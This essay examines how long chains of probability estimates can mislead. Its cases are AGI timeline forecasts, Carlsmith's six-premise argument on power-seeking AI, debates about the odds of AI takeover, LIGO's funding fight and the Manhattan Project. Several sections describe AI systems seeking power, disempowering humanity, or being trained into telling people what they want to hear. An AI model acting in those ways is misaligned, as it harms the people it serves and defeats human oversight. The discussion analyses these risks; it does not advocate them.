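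But it leaves unclear which world the forecasters were imagining. Their case for a high risk of war relied partly on the possibility of China invading Taiwan, which made nearly all the most advanced AI chips. The critic pointed out that if chip production had already expanded massively, Taiwan would probably matter less. Sanders called this "a great criticism" and said they might have assumed a distribution of factories too close to the present one. Raising the war step from 70% to 90% would bring the total to 0.5%.

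Another commenter made a similar complaint about the risk of economic depression. The authors assumed one severe depression every 200 years, which gives about a 10% chance in 20 years, and that half of such depressions would delay AGI past 2043. The commenter thought depressions less likely in a world where AI was already doing much of the work, and guessed that one financial crisis in ten would derail progress, instead of one in two. Sanders agreed that such a world would look very different, but warned against assuming that AGI could help build the factories needed to create it, since only its less capable forerunners would be available to help. He was right, though those forerunners might be doing a great deal by the 2030s. Even removing the risk of depression entirely raises the total estimate only from 0.40% to 0.42%.

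### What can be checked before 2043

A little over three of the twenty years had passed by October 2026. The price of AI services is a poor test of the running-cost step. A commenter noted in 2023 that OpenAI's GPT-4 already wrote text for much less than $25 an hour, but the step concerns nearly all work, including whatever jobs turn out to need the most computing.

Chip prices don't settle it either. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reported that price-performance had been improving by about 27% a year, which would make chips a little over twice as cost-effective by late 2026. Finding exactly that improvement would show that the trend was holding, but not how much computing AGI needs. The researcher Ajeya Cotra had estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that figure, the same H100 chips would already have run a human equivalent for $2.50 an hour in 2023. At the lower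 of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's own estimates, they were 10,000 times too expensive. The best evidence on this step is therefore how much computing AI uses to do a demanding job from start to finish.

For the learning step, Sanders committed to tests in the discussion. If self-driving taxis still struggled with crowded car parks in 2030, he would lower his forecast for AGI. If they were common across the United States but rare elsewhere, he would leave it unchanged. If they could quickly learn to drive in new places with unfamiliar signs and rules, and spread across all countries, he would raise it a lot. These tests are useful because he chose them in advance and they concern how well the systems cope with new conditions.

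The amount of chips and power needed depends on the same unknown as running costs. At 2023 efficiency, an AGI that needed as much computing as the authors estimate the brain does would draw about a gigawatt. They calculated that 100 million of them would use about as much energy as all the sunlight reaching the Earth. If AGI needed 10,000 times less computing and ran on chips ten times as efficient, each would draw about 10 kilowatts, and 100 million would need a terawatt, the output of a thousand large power stations. The construction required differs by a factor of 100,000 between these cases, so a boom in data centre construction doesn't by itself show that this step is on course.

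If everyone agreed by 2030 that the steps for algorithms, learning and running costs had all succeeded, multiplying the other seven published probabilities would give 10%. But the authors set their probabilities of avoiding derailment by war or depression expecting a finish close to the deadline. With more than a decade to spare, a delay of a few years would no longer matter much, so those probabilities should rise too. Early success would therefore be strong evidence against the 0.4% estimate, but a lack of it would be much weaker evidence in the estimate's favor, because even people who gave AGI a 10% chance by 2043 could have expected it late in the period.

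The outcome in 2043 may not settle much either. If transformative AGI does not exist by then, that will barely favour a forecaster who gave it a 0.4% chance over one who gave it 10%, because the first thought its absence 99.6% likely and the second 90%. If it does exist, that will favour the second forecaster by 25 to 1.

### Who writes the list

Changes to the list of steps move the estimate much further than most changes to a single number:

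| Change to the published estimate | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Raise the war step from 70% to 90% | 0.5% |
| Raise the running-cost step from 16% to 25% | 0.6% |
| Drop the learning step | 1.0% |
| Drop all five derailments | 1.1% |
| Add three lucky breaks at 1% each | 3.3% |
| Drop running costs and robots | 4.2% |
| Drop running costs, robots and chip production | 9.0% |

Sanders repeatedly invited critics to supply their own probabilities, and asked one of them to use the ten steps even if he preferred another framework. Using the ten steps forces a critic to be specific, but it also largely determines the answer. To reach even 10% with ten equal steps, a critic must give each one about 79%, which looks like overconfidence to anybody who has been told that no step is certain. The critic Sanders had asked declined, saying that he didn't understand the events well enough to assign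 them numbers.

One commenter proposed an estimate with only two steps, strong pressure to develop AGI and success given that pressure. He thought it hard to justify less than 10% for either, which gives a total of at least 1%. Sanders said he would put the probability of strong pressure at 100%. Combined with the commenter's 10% minimum for success, that gives at least 10%, which is 25 times the published estimate of 0.4%.

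The short list isn't better evidence than the long one. It covers every technical difficulty with a single, unexplained 10%, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave pages of reasons for their numbers. But the two lists describe the same event, so their estimates can't both be right. To find out how much of an answer comes from the evidence and how much from the way the question was divided, a forecaster could ask an opponent to write a separate list before either assigns numbers.

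## Carlsmith's six premises and the attempt to recast them as alternatives

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used a long chain of steps to argue that something was unlikely, so nobody could defeat their argument by refuting one step. The case for funding research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, is open to that attack. A leading statement of the case is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a chain of six steps ending in catastrophe. Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that later ran the AGI essay contest.

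Carlsmith put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5% and left open what anyone should do about it. A funder therefore needs a further premise, that the research would help. A programme that removed a hundredth of the risk would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points if the risk is 5%, and by 0.77 points if it is 77%, the figure one of his critics preferred.

### The six premises

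Carlsmith's premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power (such as scientific research or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. He calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

| Step, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
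| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe, drastically reducing what the future could be worth | 95% | 5.1% |

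At the third step, developers need only a system that behaves in the circumstances it actually meets, and they can test it, watch it and limit its abilities. Carlsmith expected a stricter standard, a system that would never seek power under any circumstances, to be very hard to meet. At the fourth step, he expected smaller failures to come first and serve as warnings. At the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of losing control of the world.

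Open Philanthropy asked for reviews of the report and published the reviewers' probabilities. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the third step 0.1% and the fifth 0.5%, for a total of 0.00002%. If he had accepted Carlsmith's 40% for each of those steps and kept his other four figures, his total would have been 0.7%. He wanted a better argument that AI systems would have reason to seek power, and he doubted that any disempowerment would be permanent. The lack of an argument for a step is a good reason not to raise its probability, but lowering it to 0.1% requires positive reasons to think the step is false.

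Carlsmith was unsure of his numbers. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. When he used low and high values for every step, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He treated 5% as a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen without all six steps, and said he would add a percentage point or two for that. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but did not replace his estimates for the six steps.

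### Soares's reply

Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought 5% was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he gave the steps of a three-step version from the report's appendix 85%, 95% and 95%, for a product of 77%. He then tried the six-step version off the cuff and got 69%. He took the difference as a sign that he too had failed to raise the later probabilities enough.

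Soares argued that anyone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two. If the number of steps determined the answer, halving it should have raised the answer about eightfold, but Carlsmith's three-step version gives 65% × 35% × 20%, or 4.6%. This doesn't rule out Soares's objection, because Carlsmith had tried to make the versions agree and admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

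The appendix also restates the argument in positive terms, as six ways for humanity to be fine, with a total probability of 95%. Soares pointed out that this doesn't test the argument, because any chain of steps to catastrophe can be restated as a set of alternatives for safety, one for each step that could fail. He wanted to see safety argued as a chain. For example, survival might require at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Someone trying to be modest might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares said these were not his own numbers.

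The two chains give 5% for catastrophe and 22.5% for survival. One or the other must happen, so the figures should add up to 100%, but they add up to only 27.5%. The rest belongs to futures that neither chain describes, and whoever writes a chain counts all of them toward the opposite outcome.

Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that survival needs all three conditions. A research community that was not very competent might still solve an easy problem. If humanity survives whenever all three conditions hold, and a fifth of the time otherwise, the 22.5% chance of survival rises to 38%.

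He also argued that arguments have a "true conjunctiveness" that a good list of premises should match. For example, a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them really does require several unlikely events. If one hidden factor drives several steps, he wanted to list that factor as its own step. In a 2015 forecast about Trump, that factor might have been whether Trump was an unusually effective campaigner.

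Carlsmith had the stronger argument about missing routes. Nearly any AI takeover scenario involves enormous damage and the disempowerment of humanity, so those steps are hard to avoid. The second and third steps are easier to bypass, since somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity or mishandle an easy problem, but Carlsmith didn't think such cases accounted for most of the danger. He conceded more about dependence between steps. Soares thought that few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, and Carlsmith said he had been thinking of revising the fifth step to reflect that.

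Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, argued that most futures end badly and that avoiding ruin requires many things to go right, including the technical work, the conduct of AI developers and the strategy for using AI safely. He put the chance of ruin within his contemporaries' lifetimes above 90%. He expected readers to accuse him of the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse, and granted that his conditions were correlated, because a civilisation competent enough to meet one would probably meet others. However many conditions he listed, the chance of survival could not fall below the chance that he was wrong about humanity's competence.

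### The premise put at 80%

Some of the criticism concerns a step that Carlsmith didn't write. In the comments on *epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*, a post about people who seek modest changes at AI companies, Yudkowsky mocked Carlsmith's report for giving "only an 80% chance anyone would even try to build agentic AI". Another commenter called this "false as stated". Carlsmith's 80% was the chance of strong incentives to build APS systems, a much narrower class than AI that acts on its own. Yudkowsky accepted the correction.

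Carlsmith held back the remaining 20% mainly because he thought planning and strategic awareness might prove unnecessary, since collections of specialised programs might do the same work. The commenter who corrected Yudkowsky would have said about 90%, similarly because something that narrowly failed the definition of an APS system might be more competitive by the time anyone could build one. A third person offered to bet against the 90%, using a billion dollars a year of spending as the test, but couldn't think of a definition that companies weren't already meeting. The commenter had meant far stronger incentives than that.

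Raising the step from 80% to 100% increases Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 6.4%. Yudkowsky's broader complaint is that the report's method leads to low answers. That complaint doesn't depend on this step, and the commenter who corrected him agreed with it.

### Correlation among the reviewers

*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) argues that critics of long chains worry too much about missing routes and too little about dependence between steps. Its author, who writes as AronT, compared the probabilities that Carlsmith's reviewers had given and found that reviewers who gave one step a high probability tended to give the others high probabilities too.

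AronT's explanation is that the same general beliefs affect several steps. Somebody who expects abrupt jumps in AI capability will probably think that a takeover is easier and that alignment is hard, because methods that work on today's systems may fail suddenly. If the alignment step turns out to hold, a person who had doubted it should also reconsider their belief about jumps. Like Yudkowsky, AronT thinks people rarely do this when they only imagine being wrong.

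People estimate the risk from AI partly because others have told them it is high. When a forecaster disagrees with those people, each early step that comes true is also evidence that they understand something. AronT compares this to a trader who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft, then Walmart, then Pfizer. The trader may have had separate good reasons for each bet, but should hesitate before betting against the market on Boeing.

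The reviewers' figures show how much this can matter. Nine of them gave a probability for all six steps. Suppose a reader trusts all nine equally. Averaging the nine figures for each step and multiplying the six averages gives a 5.6% chance of catastrophe. Multiplying each reviewer's six figures and then averaging the nine products gives 11.2%.

The second calculation is correct. If the first four steps come true, the reader should give more weight to the reviewers who expected them. Most of those reviewers also think the fifth step is likely, so its probability rises from 53%, the plain average, to 74%. The first calculation leaves out this reweighting, even though every reviewer's figures were already conditional on the earlier steps.

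The correlations are weak evidence, and AronT tells readers to put almost no trust in them. There were only about a dozen reviewers, and AronT left one out and filled in some of Soares's figures. In so small a group, one extreme reviewer can change the result a lot. For example, among the ten reviewers who gave figures for both the third and fifth steps, the correlation between the two is about 0.91 on the log-odds scale that AronT used, which stretches out probabilities near 0 and 1. Without Thorstad it is about 0.68. The reviewers had also read Carlsmith's numbers before choosing their own, and one of them repeated his figures exactly for three steps in a row. The gap between the two averages is more robust. Dropping Daniel Kokotajlo, whose figures give the highest total of the nine, lowers the averages to 4.0% and 7.1%, but the second is still nearly twice the first.

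Treating the premises as dependent doesn't always lead to a high estimate of the risk. In 2023 Open Philanthropy paid for forecasts from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. They thought Carlsmith's first three premises were more likely than he did, but they gave the fifth only 5%, and their direct estimate of the overall risk was 1%. Multiplying their median answers for the premises gives 0.2%, which is again below the direct estimate. However, the product of the medians can differ from the median overall estimate even when every forecaster multiplies correctly.

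### Ten routes to one outcome

Disjunctive reframing restates a case so that any one of several routes is enough for the conclusion. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) does this within a single step, the claim that AI capable of science and engineering would quickly outperform people. It describes several advantages AI might have, including speed and mathematical ability, and treats each as enough by itself.

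How much this helps depends on how the routes are related. Take ten routes to an outcome, each with a 10% chance:

| How the ten routes are related | Chance that at least one occurs |
|---|---|
| They stand or fall together | 10% |
| They share a cause, as in the example below | 28% |
| They are independent | 65% |
| No two can occur together | 100% |

For the second row, suppose there is a 20% chance that AI is very hard to control. If it is, each route has a 46% chance, and if it isn't, each has a 1% chance. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but most of the danger now comes from the same 20% of cases, those in which AI is very hard to control.

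If we know only that a case is disjunctive, we therefore know very little about its probability. For example, MIRI's advantages all depend on developers being able to build the AI, so none of them helps if they can't.

Listing separate routes to an outcome can also inflate its estimated probability, as a commenter on Kaufman's cryonics estimate had worked out. One critic of disjunctive arguments calls this a reverse multiple-stage fallacy. If ten independent routes each have a 3% chance, the true total is 26%, but an estimator who won't go below 10% for any of them will get 65%. The critic adds that people seldom do this calculation openly and just call the case disjunctive, which leaves an opponent no figure to dispute. The critic accepts that the objection works only if the estimates for the routes are too high.

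Disjunctive reframing makes research proposals harder to defend. If ten independent routes each have a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe, a programme that closes one of them lowers the total risk only from 65% to 61%. To promise safety, a researcher has to argue that the programme closes all ten. That case is conjunctive, so it is open to a weakest-link attack on the route the programme handles worst. Closing one route may also widen another. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of restricting powerful AI models to governments and trusted companies, which may prevent some disasters but make it easier for a small group to concentrate power.

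### Unpacking an event into parts

The psychological evidence for this kind of inflation comes from support theory, which Tversky and Koehler set out in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge the probability of a description, and that two descriptions of the same event can get different answers. Each description has a level of support, *s*, which is roughly the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of A as against B is then:

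P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If A is "death from natural causes", someone can unpack it into heart disease, cancer and other natural causes. The theory holds that the support for A is at most the combined support for these three parts, and usually less, because the parts remind people of possibilities that the general description left out. So people usually judge the same event more probable when its parts are listed.

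Tversky and Koehler asked students to estimate the probability that a person who had died in the United States the year before had died of various causes. On average, the students gave natural causes 58%, but they gave heart disease 22%, cancer 18% and other natural causes 33%, which add up to 73%. They gave unnatural causes 32% as a single item, but their estimates for accident, homicide and other unnatural causes added up to 53%. The six separate estimates total 126%.

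About 92% of the deaths were natural, so unpacking brought the first estimate closer to the truth and took the second further away. Experience doesn't remove the effect. Tversky and Koehler also describe an experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) on why a car might fail to start. The probability people assigned to a fault outside the battery, fuel system or engine rose from 0.22 to 0.44 when the list named the other possible faults, and car mechanics made the error too.

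Yudkowsky had this effect in mind when he accused Kaufman of an "unpacking" trick over cryonics, but it doesn't favour either form of argument. Carlsmith's six steps unpack safety, because each is a point at which catastrophe could fail to happen, while a list of routes to catastrophe unpacks danger. A fairer procedure is to write both lists in equal detail, estimate both, and require the estimates to add up to 100%. With the students' figures for deaths, dividing each side by the 126% total gives 58% for natural causes, the same as their estimate before unpacking, so the procedure cancels the inflation but doesn't correct the original error.

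### Bentham's Bulldog and Max Harms

The dispute resumed over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's book about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and offered his own chain of five probabilities, which multiply to 2.6%. He gave a 90% chance that somebody builds superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that ordinary training then fails to align them, a 30% chance that better methods fail too, a 40% chance that humanity doesn't shut the AI down after near misses, and an 80% chance that the AI is then able to kill or disempower everyone.

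He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it, since he had assumed at each step that the earlier safeguards had failed. He also pointed out that people often forget to multiply at all, so they can err in either direction. He thought Silver's case was different because if Trump got through the first few stages, he would very probably get through the rest, whereas an AI that escapes one safeguard may still be stopped by the next.

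Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that announcing the assumption isn't the same as making it properly. He objected to Bentham's Bulldog using "the outside view on each step", which means judging a step by general uncertainty instead of by its details. He imagined someone splitting the next century into years and giving humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each, because 99% sounds reasonable. That would imply a 63% chance of AI killing everyone over the century. The example shows that repeating a vague figure can badly distort the final estimate. It also supports Bentham's Bulldog on one point, because here the long chain makes the danger look too high.

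Harms's charge is strongest against the second and third steps. If ordinary training has failed to align AI, the problem is probably harder than Bentham's Bulldog expected, and he should be less confident in the better methods. Raising their chance of failure from 30% to 60% doubles the total to 5.2%. He would say that his 30% already allows for this, but we can't tell from the number alone whether it does.

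Harms also listed routes to disaster that the chain leaves out, including people misusing an obedient AI, a single rogue system among many well-behaved ones, and a gradual loss of human control. Bentham's Bulldog had counted misuse separately and put it at 8%, about three times his 2.6% for the whole chain. The 2.6% therefore covers only one kind of disaster, and a reader who takes it for the total risk from AI will greatly underestimate that risk.

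Both of them conceded some points. Bentham's Bulldog had already corrected parts of his review. Harms had argued at length that RLHF, a training method based on human ratings of an AI's answers, basically can't produce alignment, partly because it pushes an AI to tell people what they want to hear. After a reader suggested that Bentham's Bulldog had meant present alignment methods in general, not just RLHF, Harms added a note saying that much of his section on RLHF might fail.

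Even with an estimate of 2.6%, Bentham's Bulldog thought the world should do far more to prevent an AI catastrophe, and he urged readers to take jobs in alignment. He worried that the book's near-certainty of doom would lead people to press for a ban and treat everything else as futile. Harms, an alignment researcher, answered that Yudkowsky and Soares also value alignment work. He and Bentham's Bulldog disagree about whether researchers can find a solution while AI development continues at its present pace, or whether development has to stop until they understand the problem better.

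## LIGO: a long-shot experiment attacked on its hardest steps

Nobody knows yet whether Carlsmith or his critics are right about AI. A similar dispute over the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) ended on 14 September 2015, when its detectors recorded two black holes merging. Around 1990, LIGO's opponents had told Congress that it would not work, and they were right on some points.

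Gravitational waves are ripples in space that heavy objects give off as they accelerate. A passing wave stretches distances in one direction and squeezes them at right angles to it. Physicists describe its strength as a strain, the change in a distance divided by the distance itself. LIGO's designers hoped to catch waves with a strain of 10⁻²¹ or less. Over the 4 km length of each of LIGO's arms, that is a change of at most about a four-hundredth of the width of a proton.

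Each detector splits a laser beam and sends the halves down two perpendicular arms to mirrors at the far ends. If a wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other, the returning beams are slightly out of step, which alters the brightness of the light where they meet.

### Joseph Weber's bars

The search for gravitational waves began with Joseph Weber, who used aluminium cylinders that would ring faintly when a wave passed through them. In 1969 he reported that cylinders 1,000 km apart had responded simultaneously. *Robert Dicke and the naissance of experimental gravity physics, 1957-1967* (2016) puts the strain he claimed at about 10⁻¹⁶, a hundred thousand times greater than LIGO's target.

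For Weber to be right, the universe had to contain sources that were strong and frequent enough, and his signals had to come from those sources, not noise. Theorists attacked the first step. In a 1972 survey, William Press and Kip Thorne noted that Weber was seeing at least 1,000 times as many bursts as astrophysics predicted. Saulson (2019) recounts in *"Sufficiently Advanced Technology" for Gravitational Wave Detection* that they still found his evidence "fairly convincing" and allowed that astrophysics might need a major revision.

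Experimenters settled the matter by attacking the other step. Anthony Tyson at Bell Laboratories ran a more sensitive bar for three months and recorded no events. Levine and Garwin found none either, and a Glasgow group concluded that such pulses were too rare to explain Weber's results. According to *A brief history of gravitational wave research* (2016), almost everyone in the field agreed by 1975 that Weber had not detected gravitational waves.

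Weber never accepted this. In an interview with the sociologist Harry Collins, included in Cardiff University's *Webquote*, he complained that sceptics were unlikely to do the work needed to get such an experiment running properly. That is a fair reply to one failed replication but a poor one to several. The attack on Weber was sound because it produced evidence that a step was false. A better bar than his should have registered his events but didn't.

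A funder could reasonably have paid for Weber's search and later rejected his results. Saulson notes that Weber never seems to have asked how sensitive a detector would have to be. But his first bars cost only a few tens of thousands of dollars, so even a very low probability of success would have justified building them, and radio astronomy was turning up one surprise after another at the time.

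### The case for LIGO in 1989

In December 1989 the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked the National Science Foundation (NSF) to build LIGO. To detect a gravitational wave, they needed strong and frequent sources, good enough lasers, mirrors and vibration isolation, an understanding of the noise, and a way to confirm the signal.

The best-understood sources were pairs of neutron stars, the collapsed cores of dead stars, which spiral together and merge. The astrophysicist J. Paul A. Clark had argued in 1978 that they were much more common than he had thought, and general relativity gave the strength of their waves. A 1983 design study from MIT and Caltech estimated that a detector would see about ten mergers a year if it could reach 150 megaparsecs, or 490 million light years. A merger that far away would produce a strain of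 only about 10⁻²² at the detector.

The 1983 study assumed a 100-watt laser and an active system to cancel ground vibrations. By 1989 the team had no plan for building anything so good, and it proposed a 5-watt laser and passive isolation. The first detectors would still be about 1,000 times as sensitive as any before them, but about ten times short of what would guarantee a detection. They could detect neutron-star mergers out to only 30 megaparsecs. The number of mergers within range grows with the cube of the distance, so cutting the range fivefold cuts the number 125-fold:

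| Detector | Range for merging neutron stars | Mergers expected at the 1983 study's rate |
|---|---|---|
| First detectors, as proposed in 1989 | 100 million light years | one in 12 years |
| Target in the 1983 study | 490 million light years | ten a year |
| Advanced detectors, as hoped for in 1989 | nearly 3.3 billion light years | thousands a year |

Noise is anything else that moves the mirrors or disturbs the light. Caltech's prototype, with 40-metre arms, could measure a movement one-millionth of an atom's diameter. "But that's not good enough," LIGO's director, Rochus Vogt, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Caltech, MIT Join in Project*. He and his colleagues wanted to do 100 times better.

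To confirm a signal, the team planned two widely separated sites, since a local disturbance would not shake both at once. According to *Terrestrial Laser Interferometers* (2021), one site would also have a second detector, half as long, as a further check. Distance alone would not convince anyone, because Weber's bars had also been far apart.

### The opposition

In March 1991 Tyson, whose bar detector had helped to refute Weber, told the House science committee that LIGO would not be sensitive enough to measure the waves it sought. He also said the money would be better spent on small-science projects, according to The Scientist's *Notebook*, which put the cost at $211 million. The first objection was to one step in the case for LIGO, and the proposal's own figures supported that objection, at least for the first detectors. The second was about priorities and would have applied even if LIGO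 were certain to work.

In testimony published by the House Science Committee Democrats, LIGO's director recalled that some astronomers had thought that gravitational waves would never be detected and that the project was too risky and expensive for its likely payoff compared with established kinds of astronomy. Bernard Schutz, a gravitational-wave physicist, told Collins that the NSF had responded by funding LIGO as physics and keeping astronomers out of the approval process. The NSF therefore approved the project without answering some of its most likely critics.

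Schutz also feared that astronomers would ask why anyone should trust a detection from the field that had produced Weber's. Other opponents wanted the money for something else. After a radio telescope collapsed at Green Bank, West Virginia, the NSF ranked a gravitational-wave detector above a replacement telescope. The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* reported that the state's two senators resisted this ranking.

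Congress nearly stopped the project twice. *LIGO* (1999), by the science policy news service FYI, recounts that a member of a House subcommittee asked in 1990, "What's the great loss?" if nobody built it. That year LIGO got only $500,000, for research and development. In 1991 the House science subcommittee passed a bill barring construction money, but the Senate provided the full $23.5 million the administration had requested, and the final budget kept it. Senators had asked almost no questions about LIGO at their hearing, so they were not judging Tyson's argument when they voted. When the NSF announced the two sites in 1992, much of the briefing was about the benefits to the local economies.

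### Promising less from the first detectors

The proposers had already conceded that the first detectors might not be sensitive enough to find waves. They wrote that these detectors would have "significant possibilities" of success, and that if they failed, more sensitive successors would probably succeed. Matters of Gravity (2016), a physicists' newsletter, describes the plan as two sets of detectors, the first of which would more likely than not detect nothing.

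Once the project was divided into phases, an opponent had to show that no later detector in the same buildings would be good enough. That is much harder than showing that the first detectors were too weak, which the proposers themselves accepted.

Defenders of a hopeless project could give the same reply indefinitely, since they can say they expected each failure. LIGO's first phase had a safeguard against this, because the team had published the noise level it intended to reach. Anyone could check whether the detectors reached it, even if no wave ever arrived.

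A phased plan saves money only if the funder is willing to stop the project. In 1993 a House chairman asked the NSF's director, Walter Massey, whether projects like LIGO take on "a political life of their own" once started. Massey said yes, and people laughed. But that October, Congress canceled the superconducting super collider, a giant particle accelerator. In the late 1990s, members of a National Academy of Sciences committee privately told LIGO's backers that physicists could support only one large upgrade.

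Prototypes made it easier to believe that later progress would come. A group at Garching, near Munich, had built interferometers based on a leaked proposal by Rainer Weiss, the MIT physicist who designed the first version of LIGO. *Gravitational-wave research as an emerging field in the Max Planck Society* (2020) quotes a member of the group recalling Weiss saying that LIGO would not have been funded without the group's results.

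A few small laboratory groups also had to learn to run a very large project, a step the technical chain had left out. Richard Isaacson, the NSF official responsible for the field, saw this early and had the 1983 study bring in engineering firms, but it remained a problem for years. The Los Angeles Times' *Researchers Make Waves on Gravity Study Effort* (1993) reported that Vogt had once locked Ronald Drever, a leading designer of the instruments, out of his office in a dispute over whether to keep to the schedule or do more research. In 1994 Barry Barish, who had run large particle physics experiments, took over. He reorganized the project and in 1997 opened its scientific work to researchers from other universities.

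### How the attacks turned out

The first detectors began observing in 2002, reached their design sensitivity in 2005 and ran until 2010 without detecting a gravitational wave. Tyson had been right about them. At the merger rate in the 1983 study, even five years of uninterrupted running at the planned range would have given only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a neutron-star merger.

But his case against building LIGO also depended on nobody closing the gap, and later work closed it. By 1999 the team had a design with a 180-watt laser and mirrors hanging from glass fibres, which it could attach with a technique developed for a satellite. Installation of these advanced detectors began in late 2010, and they detected a gravitational wave during their first observing run.

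Some of the most serious doubts about noise came from people who had worked on LIGO. In 1996 Vogt told Collins that the prototype had twice the predicted noise after a change in its optical arrangement, and that eight months of work had not fixed the problem. He feared worse trouble in a detector a hundred times as long. Barish replied in 2000 that this was "technical noise", caused by faults that careful work can remove, and challenged the doubters to name a source of noise that such work couldn't remove. He had a model that matched the prototype's noise to within a factor of two.

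Collins pointed out that LIGO would need power recycling, which sends escaping light back into the instrument, and that the prototype in Barish's comparison had not used it. Barish admitted that power recycling could introduce more technical noise. The first detectors took three years to reach their design sensitivity after their first observing run, so Vogt had reason to expect difficulties, but his evidence did not show that they were insurmountable.

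The sources turned out better than LIGO's defenders had promised. The first signal came from two black holes of 36 and 29 times the mass of the Sun, and LIGO physicist Peter Shawhan says in APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2025) that black holes have proved more common than the team anticipated. Any sufficiently strong and frequent source would have satisfied this step, and the 1989 proposal had listed merging black holes among the things an advanced detector could find. In August 2017, the detectors also caught a neutron-star merger 40 megaparsecs away. Schutz, in *10 Years of GW Astronomy*, counts well over 200 detections since the first.

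The first signal was an unusually easy test of the confirmation step, because it stood well clear of the noise and had the shape physicists had predicted for merging black holes. In 1998 Weiss had proposed that nobody announce a detection until scientists had analysed the data from every instrument running at the time, anywhere in the world. This caution would have mattered more for a faint or puzzling signal.

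The opponents' criticism held up best on cost. The 1983 study estimated about $100 million. In 1986, Physics Today's *Searching for gravity waves with interferometers* estimated $50 to $60 million, with detectors running as early as 1991. The facilities had cost almost $300 million when they opened in 1999, before any upgrade. Inflation explains part of the increase, and the estimates may not have covered the same work. But for a prize of fixed value, a fivefold rise in cost raises the break-even probability fivefold, which damages the case more than most doubts about a single step would.

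The detection doesn't answer the objection about priorities, because nobody knows what the smaller projects would have found. In 1993, Vogt denied that LIGO was taking money from other physics, saying that Congress funded it as a separate item in the NSF's budget. That answers a complaint about existing grants, but Congress could still have spent the money on other science.

### Judging from one success

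Rejecting any project with even one unproven step would have ended LIGO in 1990. Nobody had shown that the lasers and isolation could reach the required sensitivity, or that a full-sized detector would have no unexpected noise. No gravitational-wave detector had tested the estimated rate of mergers either.

The same rule would have correctly rejected the cryogenic bars, because there was a good case against their expected sources. After Weber's claims collapsed, several groups cooled bars to within a few degrees of absolute zero to reduce noise. They mainly hoped to detect a supernova in our own galaxy. Such supernovae happen perhaps once or a few times a century, and to be detected, one would have had to emit waves as strong as anyone thought possible. The groups ran detectors through the 1980s and 1990s without a confirmed detection, and later estimates of the waves from supernovae were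 much lower.

The rule would have rejected both projects without comparing them, so its correct rejection of the bars doesn't count in its favor. A judge in 1990 could have compared them. LIGO had a source whose strength physicists could calculate, and its designers knew which improvements would bring that source within range. The bars could succeed only if gravitational waves reaching Earth were about as strong as theory allowed. The comparison is easier in hindsight, though, and Saulson, who worked on LIGO from the early 1980s, says the right choice between the two technologies was far from clear in 1974.

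LIGO's success doesn't show how likely success was in 1990 either. The NSF's governing board approved the advanced detectors in 2008, before LIGO had detected anything. If the board had refused, the 1989 proposal would have been just as good a bet, but people would now remember LIGO as a $300 million failure and Tyson's testimony as a warning that Congress should have heeded.

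## The Manhattan Project: several routes to one goal

If LIGO's first detectors failed, its defenders could later put better ones in the same buildings. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, pursued its alternatives at the same time. Anyone can try to reframe an argument as disjunctive on paper, but these alternatives were factories, and the largest cost about half a billion dollars each.

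The project had to produce enough explosive material, design a weapon that would set it off, and do both before the war ended. Two materials looked possible, uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, according to Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010), and is chemically almost identical to the rest. Plutonium forms when the common kind of uranium absorbs neutrons in a reactor.

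### Why the leaders would not choose

In May 1942 James Conant, who helped to direct the work, judged five methods of making the material about equally likely to succeed. Smyth (1945) lists them in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*. Three separated out uranium-235, which is slightly lighter than the rest of the uranium. Gaseous diffusion pumped a uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross a little faster. The electromagnetic method bent a beam of charged uranium atoms with a magnet, and the lighter atoms curved more sharply. Centrifuges spun the gas so that the heavier molecules collected at the outside. The other two methods made plutonium in reactors, one using graphite to slow the neutrons and the other using heavy water.

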